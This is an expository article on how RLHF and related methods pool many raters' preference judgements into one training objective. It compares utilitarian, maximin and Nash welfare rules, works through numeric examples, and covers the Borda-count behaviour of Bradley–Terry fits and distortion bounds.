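# Utilitarian, maximin and hybrid rules for pooling human feedback in AI training

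## How many people's judgements become one training objective

A pooling rule for human feedback turns many people's judgements of an AI model's answers into a single objective for training the model. Developers need one because the large language models behind chatbots learn part of their behaviour from people who compare answers and mark the better one, and those people often want different things. A utilitarian rule adds up everyone's benefit and picks the model with the largest total. A maximin rule picks the model under which the worst-off person or group does best. Hybrid rules lie between the two. All of them come from welfare economics and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

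Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known technique for training on human comparisons. Most of the pooling happens in one of its steps, which looks like ordinary statistics.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A developer first trains a language model to continue text, mostly from the internet. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but answers questions badly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this early training, completes the sentence and then continues with fragments about executive orders and search listings. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages, names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

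The developer first fine-tunes the model on good examples in question-and-answer form. The model then writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater, a person whose judgements are used in training, picks the better one. Some versions ask raters to rank or score a larger set of responses.

A comparison is only a choice between two texts, while training needs a number for any text the model might produce. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that every response y has a score r(y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y to another response y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

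P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic curve. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The reward model is the learned version of r. It is usually a language model itself, which the developer adjusts until the raters' actual choices come out as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising, over all comparisons, the sum of

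log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

A comparison adds almost nothing to this sum when the reward model scores the winner far above the loser, and a lot when it scores them in the wrong order. Once fitted, the reward model is used in place of human judgement on material no rater has seen. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it has to generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to the wider population.

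The last step is the reinforcement learning. A policy is a trained model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become likelier. The reward model is only a proxy, though, and optimising a proxy too hard exploits its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

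average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the new policy and π₀ is the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and equals zero when they are identical. A larger β weakens the penalty and lets the policy move further from the starting model. In the ideal case, this objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response y by e^(β × r(y)), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

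Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It solves the same optimisation problem, so it still pools people's judgements.

### When raters disagree

Suppose 100 raters compare two responses and 70 choose the first. The Bradley–Terry fit puts the score gap at ln(70/30), about 0.85, because σ(0.85) is 0.70. This result could come from 100 raters with the same taste, each of whom would pick the first response seven times in ten, or from 70 raters who always prefer the first response and 30 who always prefer the second. In the first case, 0.85 is an estimate of a preference the raters share, but in the second it is a compromise set by the fitting procedure that matches no rater's preference.

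Later training can tilt the result further toward the majority. Suppose the starting model gives these two responses equal probability and no others matter. With β at 1, the best policy produces the first response 70% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 5, it does so 98.6% of the time, leaving 1.4% for the response that 30 people preferred. Halpern and colleagues warn of this effect, in which small differences in reward cause large shifts in probability. They also report that many prominent deployments take a majority vote among raters before fitting anything. A 70–30 split then enters the data as if it were unanimous.

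Their conclusion is that under real disagreement reward modelling stops being only estimation and becomes aggregation. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, had already traced the problem to an assumption: RLHF methods suppose that one true reward function lies behind everybody's choices, with noise on top. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, make the point for machine learning in general. Loss functions act as aggregation rules, they write, often without anyone examining the values built into them. (The rule inside a pooled Bradley–Terry fit is close to an old voting method, the Borda count.)

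All this matters because raters don't differ mainly through carelessness. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on research into text labelling that attributes disagreement to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values as well as to error. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It analyses the instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an AI model, in their own words, as part of a survey. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value reached 25%. Yet people meant different things by truthfulness: some wanted sourced claims, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views.

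Those percentages are rough, because the answers averaged 40 words and two human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). Respondents who left a value out of a short answer also may not have opposed it. Conflict is clearer where some respondents asked for things that others wanted kept out, such as human-like behaviour and strict guardrails, and no single setting of a model satisfies both groups.

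### Where human comparisons enter training in 2026

Pooled human comparisons are now one of several training inputs. Lambert divides post-training, the training that follows text prediction, into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF dominates the preference stage, but AI feedback can replace some of the human feedback there. In constitutional AI, a feedback model receives written principles and two responses, and its probability of choosing each response becomes training data for the reward model.

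The leading companies also write longer documents on how their models should behave. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, post-training aims at the values in a document called Claude's constitution, while paid crowd workers still help through "preference selection". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents its own document as a target for training and evaluation, and adds that no single method teaches everything in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that trains the model to reason before it answers, which helps it follow the company's guidelines. OpenAI lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for the earlier GPT-5.6. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each of these inputs counts, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale complain of little transparency about the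 process.

When training relies on a written document, the aggregation problem arises in writing the document. Somebody has to decide who contributes principles and which principle takes priority when two conflict. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, public feedback informs revisions, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text.

### Weights and welfare functions

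A developer who wants to pool judgements openly has to make two decisions, which are easily confused. The first is how much weight to give each person, and the second is which welfare function to use. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person or group, and a welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's utilities into one number for training to maximise.

In ordinary RLHF, the weights are largely a by-product of how raters are recruited. A rater who judges 1,000 pairs contributes ten times as many terms to the sum as one who judges 100, and a person who isn't recruited contributes none. Conitzer and colleagues report that past projects found raters through Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and similar services. If those contractors do not resemble the population, the resulting policy optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences, according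 to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calls the usual method anonymous RLHF, because the model is fitted without regard to who made each judgement. The paper uses each person's welfare weight only in a separate calculation of how a little more data from one person on one question would change overall welfare. That change is the distance between the person's view on the question and the pooled model's, multiplied by how strongly a shift on that question affects weighted welfare once the model is in use. By this measure, pooling distorts welfare most where the training data systematically misrepresent people on questions that are important at deployment.

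Weights can be assigned to groups as well as to individuals. A group here is a set of raters or users with similar preferences, defined by demographics or found by a clustering algorithm. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the right weights for such groups may differ between stages of development, such as data collection and setting the training objective. They want the public to set the weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers.

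Fixing people's weights does not determine the welfare function. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, everyone counts equally. One response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. A rule that averages utilities scores them equally, since both average 2. A rule that multiplies utilities ranks the first response higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

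*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) presents a training method that learns a separate reward for each party, then combines the rewards with a welfare function the designer chooses. The paper mainly uses a product of utilities, but it also considers the average and the minimum, and shows that as data accumulate, the error bound shrinks at the same rate for all three. At least in this setting, the choice of function mostly determines what the policy is trained to maximize and has little effect on how hard the rewards are to learn.

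Stated for groups of different sizes, the three rules are:

- The utilitarian rule maximises the population-weighted average of utilities.
- The maximin rule maximises the utility of the worst-off group.
- The Nash rule maximises the product of utilities, each raised to the power of its group's population share, or equivalently the weighted sum of their logarithms.

The Nash rule is a hybrid rule. Others include weighted mixtures of the average and the minimum, and rules that maximise the average provided nobody falls below a set floor.

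### Three groups and three policies

Suppose a developer has three candidate policies, X, Y and Z, and three groups of users. Group A makes up 70% of users, group B 20% and group C 10%. Each policy gives each group a utility, with higher numbers better. The Nash rule maximises the weighted geometric mean, shown in the last column.

| Policy | A (70%) | B (20%) | C (10%) | Weighted average | Minimum | Weighted geometric mean |
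|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 5 | 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Y | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.8 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |

The utilitarian rule selects X because it has the highest weighted average utility, 0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.4. Maximin selects Z because its worst-off group has a utility of 6, the highest minimum of the three. The Nash rule selects Y because 7^0.7 × 7^0.2 × 5^0.1 is about 6.8, compared with 6.4 for X and 6 for Z. The three rules therefore select three different models from the same utilities and population shares.

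The weights can change the winner too. If the developer gives each group a weight of one third, whatever its size, the average for X falls to 5, Y's is 6.3 and Z's stays at 6, so the utilitarian rule now chooses Y. The Nash rule still chooses Y. Group shares don't affect maximin, which would choose Z whether group C made up 10% of users or 1%. But maximin does depend on which groups are included. If the developer recruits nobody from C and leaves that group out, the minimum becomes 5 under X, 7 under Y and 6 under Z, and maximin switches to Y.

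A developer running ordinary RLHF doesn't have the utilities in this table. Suppose the raters are representative of the users, and each compares typical responses from X and Y and picks the one that gives them higher utility. Everyone in A picks X and everyone in B and C picks Y, which produces a 70–30 split, the same as for the 100 raters above. The split doesn't show that X is worth two points more than Y to each member of A and four points less to each member of C.

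## Measuring what people want: the information each rule requires

To fill in a table of utilities like the one for X, Y and Z, a developer needs a scale that means the same thing for every group. Economists use the term "interpersonal comparison of utility" for comparing one person's or group's utility with another's. Examples are "group C loses more under X than group A gains" and "group C is worse off than group A."

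Choices alone don't determine the scale of utilities. Group C prefers Z to Y and Y to X, and utilities of 1 for X, 5 for Y and 6 for Z fit that ranking. So do 10, 50 and 60, or 1, 2 and 100. A developer who picks one set of numbers assumes something about how C's experience compares with other people's.

### What each rule has to compare

| Rule | Comparison needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Differences in utility, across groups | Moving from X to Y gains each member of C more than it costs each member of A |
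| Maximin | Levels of utility, across groups | Under Y, C is worse off than A |
| Nash | Ratios of utility, from a meaningful zero | C's utility is five times as high under Y as under X |

The table draws on theorems that Amartya Sen, Peter Hammond, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in the 1970s. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) sets out the combined results. They assume that a rule produces a ranking whatever utilities people have, ranks any two options using only people's utilities for those two, respects unanimous preferences and treats everybody alike. They also assume that the ranking stays the same when the utilities are rewritten in a way that preserves every meaningful comparison.

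If nothing is comparable between people, no rule satisfies all of these conditions. This is Arrow's impossibility theorem, and it holds even if we measure each person's strength of preference on a private scale. If only differences in utility are comparable, only the sum of utilities satisfies the conditions. If only levels are comparable, only the minimum and the maximum do. If both levels and differences are comparable, all three rules are possible, and a meaningful zero point adds rules based on logarithms or powers of utility, including the Nash rule.

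In the worked example, these comparisons can change which policy a rule selects. Suppose the members of C have been using too narrow a scale, and the developer triples their utilities to correct for it. Y's average rises to 7.8 and X's only to 7.6, so the utilitarian rule switches from X to Y. Maximin also switches to Y. The Nash rule's choice stays the same, because tripling one group's utilities multiplies every policy's score by the same factor.

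Adding 10 points to everyone's utilities, by contrast, doesn't change what the utilitarian rule and maximin choose, but it switches the Nash rule to X, because the weighted geometric mean becomes 17.2 for X and 16.8 for Y. A developer who uses the Nash rule therefore has to define zero utility, for instance as being no better off than without the model.

### Rescaling the example

Because raters use scales differently, a developer may want to standardise their scores. One common method gives each group's least favourite policy a 0 and its favourite a 1, and rescales the rest linearly between them. Group A's utilities of 9, 7 and 6 become 1, 0.33 and 0.

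| Policy | A (70%) | B (20%) | C (10%) | Weighted average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Y | 0.33 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Z | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule still picks X, but maximin switches from Z to Y. On the original scale, every group had a utility of 6 under Z. Rescaling turns group A's 6 into a 0, the same score C gets under X, where C's original utility was 1. The groups' preferences haven't changed, but the developer has assumed that the distance between best and worst matters equally to everyone, which is itself an interpersonal comparison.

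### Indifferent or divided

Before considering scales, a developer needs data that show how preferences vary across people, and standard comparison data often don't. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that such datasets typically omit rater identifiers, so each person may contribute as little as one bit of information.

Suppose each rater compares one formal response with one informal response. In one population, nobody cares about formality. In another, half the people prefer formal responses by a score gap of 2, and the other half prefer informal ones by the same gap.

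In the indifferent population, everyone picks at random, so the formal response wins half the time. In the divided population, under the Bradley–Terry model, those who like formality pick the formal response 88% of the time and the others pick it 12% of the time, which also averages to 50%. The average is 50% whatever the size of the gap t, because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. Adding more raters doesn't help tell the two populations apart, since it only confirms the 50%.

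In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) use this argument to prove that one two-way comparison per person cannot identify the distribution of preferences, even with infinitely many people. Ge and colleagues explain what this means for welfare. People might be divided over humour instead of formality. A developer who wants to avoid very unequal outcomes should choose a response that is neutral on the divisive feature, but every comparison splits 50–50 in both cases, so the data don't show which feature that is.

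Whether single comparisons reveal at least the average utility depends on the model's assumptions. Ge and colleagues prove that they do, while *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) calls learning the average reward from anonymous preferences impossible. Ge and colleagues represent each person's tastes as a vector of weights on features of a response, and give all the vectors the same length. In their main model people always choose the response they like better, so someone who cares ten times as much about everything gives exactly the same answers. Giving the vectors equal length fixes by assumption how strongly each person cares, which the answers don't reveal, much like the 0-to-1 rescaling.

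Without such an assumption, the logistic curve compresses strong preferences. A score gap of 0.5 moves a rater's chance of picking the better response 12 points above 50%, while a gap ten times as large moves it 49 points, only about four times as far. *The Sign Estimator* finds that standard pooling can be biased as a result, giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

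### What a second comparison adds

The remedy is to ask people twice and keep each person's answers linked. In the indifferent population, a rater who picks the formal response the first time is no more likely to pick a formal one the second time, so the two answers agree in 50% of cases. In the divided population, they agree in 79% of cases because each rater leans the same way both times. This higher agreement reveals the split even though the overall win rate is still 50%.

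A single question with three options can do the same job. The third option could be a response of middling formality. Indifferent people choose each option a third of the time. In the divided population, with a gap of 2 between neighbouring options, the formal and informal responses get about 44% each and the middle one gets 12%. In both populations, any two of the three would still tie 50–50 in a head-to-head comparison.

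Three sets of results make this general, under different conditions:

- Ge and colleagues show that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, that the developer can construct a comparison in any direction of the feature space, and that all preference vectors have equal length.
- Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three responses per person is enough. Their model also has a weighted sum of features, and the three-way choices need sufficient variety.
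- Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, treat people's utilities for a fixed set of items as draws from a joint normal distribution. Best-of-three choices identify both the averages and the correlations, once the researchers fix an arbitrary zero and overall scale. For any such distribution, infinitely many others would produce the same pairwise results.

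Identifying a distribution in principle is easier than estimating it. Ge and colleagues give upper bounds on how many people a developer needs, in terms of d, the number of features. For the average, the bound grows in proportion to d. For the fourth moment, a statistic that captures the extremes of the distribution, it grows with the square of d if each person answers four comparisons, but with roughly the fourteenth power if each answers two. Language models represent text with hundreds or thousands of features, so two comparisons per person are better suited to measuring the spread of utilities than to recovering every detail of their distribution.

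So far, the method of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues has improved predictions much more on artificial data than on real data. They tested it by predicting a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. On artificial data with strong correlations and no average differences between items, training on best-of-three choices gave 79% accuracy, against 50% for the same kind of model trained on pairs. On real data about sushi, where average popularity explained most of people's choices, the figures were 68% and 65%, and a standard model that ignores correlations reached 66%.

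Correlations were more useful for choosing a set of items. The standard model selected two kinds of tuna as the best two-item sushi menu. The best-of-three model replaced one of them with sea urchin, a divisive choice that appealed to people less keen on tuna.

All of these methods still require interpersonal comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues use a model in which people who choose more consistently have larger utilities. Treating these utilities as welfare assumes that equally consistent people care equally strongly, but a careful rater may make fewer mistakes than one with stronger preferences.

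A forced choice can also make raters appear to disagree when they don't. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from answers that fit neither option, such as "about equal". A tie option would let the indifferent raters in the example say so.

### Ratings and response times

Developers can ask raters how strongly they prefer one response to another. Ge and colleagues say many preference datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak, and they think people find this easier to report than a number for each response. In their model, a person reports a strong preference when the utility gap exceeds a threshold. For almost any threshold, asking each person one such question identifies the whole distribution. Ge and colleagues don't give a bound on how many people this takes, and they need a richer set of possible questions than they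 do for ordinary comparisons.

Training can use these ratings too. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two adjustments to the Bradley–Terry fit, both from earlier work called HelpSteer2-Preference. One gives a comparison more weight when the rater states a stronger preference. The other adds a margin, so that the fit favors a larger gap between the winner's score and the loser's when the preference is strong.

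Both adjustments assume that raters mean the same thing by the same words. The threshold in Ge and colleagues' model is the same for everyone, but in practice one person says "strongly" about a misplaced comma and another uses the word only for insults. If such habits differ between groups, the weighting favours whichever group uses stronger language. Giving raters a few of the same test questions would reveal some of these differences, though it wouldn't show whether two people who both say "strongly" care equally.

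Response times provide information about preferences that raters don't have to report. Halpern and colleagues point to recent work by Federico Echenique and others on estimating preferences from them. People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better for them. In the formality example, if raters split 50–50, quick answers would suggest that the population is divided, and slow answers would suggest that it is indifferent. But response times also depend on reading speed, interruptions and the length of the responses being compared. A developer would need to correct for each rater's usual pace, and that correction again assumes something about how people compare.

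### Groups by demographics or by clustering

Maximin over individuals has a sampling problem that asking better questions can't solve. A random sample of 1,000 makes it easy to estimate the average utility of a million users, but not the lowest, because the sample has only a 0.1% chance of including the worst-off user. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that no better guarantee is possible for the minimum without further assumptions about how utilities are distributed. Developers who want to protect the worst-off therefore usually work with groups, whose average utilities they can estimate.

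Demographic groups are known before training starts. A developer can recruit set numbers from each, compare the sample with a census, and publish results that members recognise as being about them. But people of the same age, sex or region often disagree. Suppose the developer in the worked example divides users into north and south, and each region has the same 70–20–10 mix of groups A, B and C. Both regions then have average utilities of 7.4 under X, 6.8 under Y and 6 under Z. Maximin over regions therefore picks X, as the utilitarian rule does, and group C gets a utility of 1.

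Clustering groups raters by their answers. Chidambaram and colleagues assume a fixed number of hidden rater types and start with one copy of the language model for each. Their algorithm uses how well each copy predicts all of a rater's choices to estimate the probability that the rater belongs to each type. It then retrains each copy, giving more weight to the raters who probably belong to its type, and repeats both steps. A rater can belong partly to several types, whereas MaxMin-RLHF, a maximin training method, assigns each rater to a single cluster.

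The chosen policy depends heavily on the number of clusters. If the developer asks for two, the algorithm could well merge groups B and C, which both prefer Y and Z to X. The merged group has average utilities of 3.7 under X, 6.3 under Y and 6 under Z, so maximin picks Y. With three clusters that match A, B and C, maximin picks Z. The same people with the same utilities can end up with any of the three policies, depending on how the developer groups them.

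Clustering also depends on how the developer collected the data, and for the reasons above it needs several answers per rater or richer questions. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that prompts are assigned to raters at random. If raters write their own prompts, a cluster may reflect a shared interest in programming rather than a shared view about how a model should behave. The members of a cluster also don't know they belong to it, so nobody can speak for it or object to how the developer has defined it.

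Demographics are better for checking who is missing from the data, while clusters are better for finding disagreement among the people in it. A developer could recruit by demographics, then cluster the answers and report how the chosen policy changes with the number of clusters.

### Whom to ask for more feedback

Human labels are expensive, and developers increasingly let AI models predict what people would prefer. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, ask how to allocate a limited number of human labels when the goal is to maximize a particular welfare function.

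The population consists of personas, which are simulated users with written profiles and artificial preferences. A small model first predicts every persona's choice in every comparison, and the developer can replace 20% of these predictions with the true answers. A persona's "utility" is one minus the average squared error of its labels. This measures how accurately the training data represent the persona, but not how well the trained model serves it.

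One of the welfare function's two settings doubles the weight of a target group, in this case a random 10% of the personas. The other gives extra weight to personas whose preferences the labels represent badly, and at its extreme approaches maximin. Three larger AI models estimate where the small model's predictions are likely to be wrong. The method then repeatedly picks the comparison whose true answer would raise estimated welfare most, and updates that persona's utility before picking the next. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best possible selection, given the estimates. It would miss errors that all the models share.

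The researchers ran the selection as a simulation on existing labels. In the collection of African personas with equal weights, average utility was 81.9% before adding any true labels, 85.5% after adding a random fifth of them, and 90.4% with the new method. For the worst-represented tenth, the figures were 77.1%, 81.8% and 87.5%. Results in the other three main collections were similar.

Of the two welfare settings, group weight had a much larger effect. Doubling the target group's weight raised its utility by 9 to 10 percentage points and directed over a third of the budget to it. With equal weights, the strongest priority the researchers tested for badly represented personas raised the utility of the lowest tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. Choosing comparisons where the predictions were wrong had already produced most of the gain.

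Ding and colleagues then trained policies on the resulting data. A policy trained only on AI labels had lower average prediction accuracy than one trained entirely on true labels. Using both welfare settings, the method closed 75–86% of that gap, compared with 50–59% for the existing selection method BAL-PM. Varying the welfare settings in two of the collections changed each outcome for personas seen in training by at most 0.13 points, while the method's advantage over random selection, and over selection by the small model's uncertainty, was at least 0.37 points. In these tests, finding informative comparisons affected the trained policy more than deciding whose accuracy to prioritise.

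Thirteen people also ranked responses from four policies by how well they suited a given persona, without knowing which policy produced each response. On this scale, where 1 is best, the new method's average rank was 2.30, compared with 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for training on all the true labels. The policy trained on all the true labels came first more often than the new method, in 38% of cases compared with 27%.

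## Adding up utilities, and how near ordinary training comes to it

The best-known argument for the utilitarian rule is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries, such as a coin toss that leads to policy X on heads and policy Z on tails. A lottery gives each person an expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. In the worked example, this coin toss gives an expected utility of 7.5 to each member of group A, 5.5 to each member of B and 3.5 to each member of C.

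Harsanyi's premises are:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Whoever chooses for society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some number, the social utility.
- If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking is indifferent too.

None of these mentions adding people's utilities together, yet they imply that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. To see why, write each lottery as a list of expected utilities, one per person. By the indifference premise, two lotteries with the same list have the same social utility, so social utility W depends only on the list. Now toss a coin between a lottery with list u and a lottery with list v. Everyone's expected utility lies halfway between the two, and because society also ranks by expected value, so does the social utility:

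W(½u + ½v) = ½W(u) + ½W(v)

The same holds for any other odds. A function that respects mixtures in this way has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Doubling someone's utilities and halving that person's weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so giving everyone equal weight still requires a common scale. Amartya Sen and John Weymark also questioned whether the utilities in the theorem, which represent choices among lotteries, measure how well off people are.

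The economist Peter Diamond rejected the premise about social choice. Suppose one policy benefits only Ann and another benefits only Bob, by the same amount. A utilitarian who weights them equally is indifferent between the two policies, and so must also be indifferent between picking one outright and tossing a coin to decide. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance. A defender of the theorem can answer that if Ann and Bob value having a chance, that value belongs in their utilities.

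Harsanyi also argued from the perspective of an impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone affected by the choice, with that person's tastes and circumstances. An observer who maximises expected utility will choose the policy with the highest average utility. In the worked example, that means accepting a 10% chance of a utility of 1 under X in return for a 70% chance of 9. Harsanyi later used this reasoning against maximin. It also implies a prediction that people behind a veil of ignorance, who don't know which position they will occupy, will choose to maximise average utility.

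Someone might find that gamble too risky. Harsanyi answers that utilities derived from choices among lotteries already include people's attitudes to risk, so adding an allowance for caution would count those attitudes twice. His answer doesn't apply to utilities that a developer gets by asking people to rate responses out of ten.

### Three objections and the replies

The philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. It makes sense to accept a bad morning for a better afternoon, because the same person enjoys the afternoon. But when policy X replaces policy Y, each member of A gains two points, each member of B loses two and each member of C loses four. The average rises by 0.6, but C's members receive none of A's gain.

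Utilitarians reply that staying with Y leaves each member of A two points worse off, and nobody compensates A either. If everyone gets the same policy and people disagree about it, any rule will make some people lose for others' benefit. This reply is more convincing when the losers change from one decision to the next. A user with mixed tastes will win on some prompts and lose on others, while a group with consistently unusual preferences may lose on most of them.

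Critics also worry that a majority can outweigh a minority. It can, because the utilitarian rule allows small benefits to many people to outweigh a severe harm to a few. A utilitarian has to accept that or argue that the utilities understate the harm. But the rule also counts the size of each gain or loss, so a minority with enough at stake can outweigh a majority. If C's utility under X fell below −5, Y would have the higher average, even though C makes up only a tenth of users.

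Because intensity counts, people also have a reason to exaggerate it. If C tripled its reported utilities, the rule would switch from X to Y, and C would avoid its least favourite policy. Group A could then triple its reported utilities too. The usual reply is that exaggeration makes utilities harder to measure but doesn't show that maximising their sum is the wrong aim. A developer can limit everyone to the same scale, or use a procedure in which people gain nothing by lying.

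*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* analyses procedures of this second kind, which economists call strategyproof. One takes a vote on each question and records only which side people prefer. Another, random dictatorship, picks a person at random, with chances fixed in advance, and answers as that person would. People gain nothing by exaggerating, because neither procedure uses how strongly they feel. For the same reason, a majority with a weak preference can override a minority with a strong one. The paper proves that, in the worst case, random dictatorship delivers an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable welfare.

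Ordinary training on comparisons makes a similar trade.

### The Borda count inside a Bradley–Terry fit

The Borda score of a response is its chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the 18th century. A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses in order of Borda score if it can assign any value to each response and is trained on unlimited comparisons. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof and trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

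Suppose raters compare every pair of responses equally often, and let P(y, z) be the share who prefer y to z. The fit chooses the scores r that make these shares as probable as possible. Raising r(y) slightly changes the fitting error in proportion to the sum, over all responses z, of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)

At the best fit this sum is zero, so for every response y

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z)

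The right-hand side is y's Borda score, if we count y against itself as a tie. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Suppose raters in the worked example always choose the policy that gives them more utility. From best to worst, group A ranks the policies X, Y, Z, group B ranks them Y, Z, X, and group C ranks them Z, Y, X.

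| Policy | Beats X | Beats Y | Beats Z | Borda score | Average utility | Average if A's utility for X is 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 7.4 | 6.35 |
| Y | 30% | – | 90% | 0.60 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Z | 30% | 10% | – | 0.20 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Here ordinary training agrees with the utilitarian rule and ranks X first. But if A's utility for X falls from 9 to 7.5, A still prefers X to Y, and every comparison stays the same. So the reward model still ranks X first, although Y now has the highest average utility.

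According to Halpern and colleagues, taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. X wins both of its contests in the table, so the two rules agree. If A made up 60% of users and B 30%, X would still win both contests, but Y would have the higher Borda score, 0.65 against 0.60. X would have the higher average utility, 7.0 against 6.8, so Copeland would match the utilitarian rule and Borda would not. With A at 51% and B at 39%, the two rules would make the same picks, but Y would have the higher average utility, so only Borda would match the utilitarian rule.

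Borda scores reward broad acceptability. Y does well because 90% of people prefer it to Z, even when a majority prefers X to Y. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The scores also depend on which alternatives raters see. Suppose the developer samples three near-identical versions of Z alongside X and Y. X still wins 70% of its comparisons, but Y now wins 75%, because three of its four opponents are versions of Z. The ranking of X and Y has reversed, although no rater's preferences have changed. Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, so such duplicates are likely.

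Real reward models use the same parameters for every response, so they can't score each one independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies rewards with a linear structure and shows that Bradley–Terry fits, and broad generalisations of them, fail basic axioms of social choice theory. The Borda result therefore describes an ideal case that training only approximates.

### Distortion

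Raters' choices reveal a little about how strong their preferences are, but only if those choices are partly random. Such raters pick the response they prefer more reliably when the difference matters more to them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility a method can lose when it learns only from such choices. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, while 5 means that some population gets only a fifth of the average utility it could have had.

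They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(k × (u(x) − u(y)))

A larger k means more reliable choices. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(k) = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

The bound is about 1.08 when k is 1, 2.5 when k is 5 and 5 when k is 10. It grows because the logistic curve compresses strong preferences more when k is larger.

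The proof uses a population in which the comparisons are useless. With k = 10, for example, 4.8% of people could have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others, while everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. Every comparison then splits 50–50, because the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, five times the others' average of about 0.0095. A method that relies on these comparisons can only guess, and with many responses to choose from, it will almost always miss the special one.

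Asking each person for several comparisons could reveal the minority, but Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method that gives no more than an equal share of probability to a response that loses every majority contest. In their setting, this includes ordinary RLHF.

| Method | Policy free to move anywhere | Policy must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least D(k) | at least D(k) |
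| Nash learning from human feedback | D(k) | D(k) |
| RLHF | between about k, for large k, and D(k)² | at least exponential in k |

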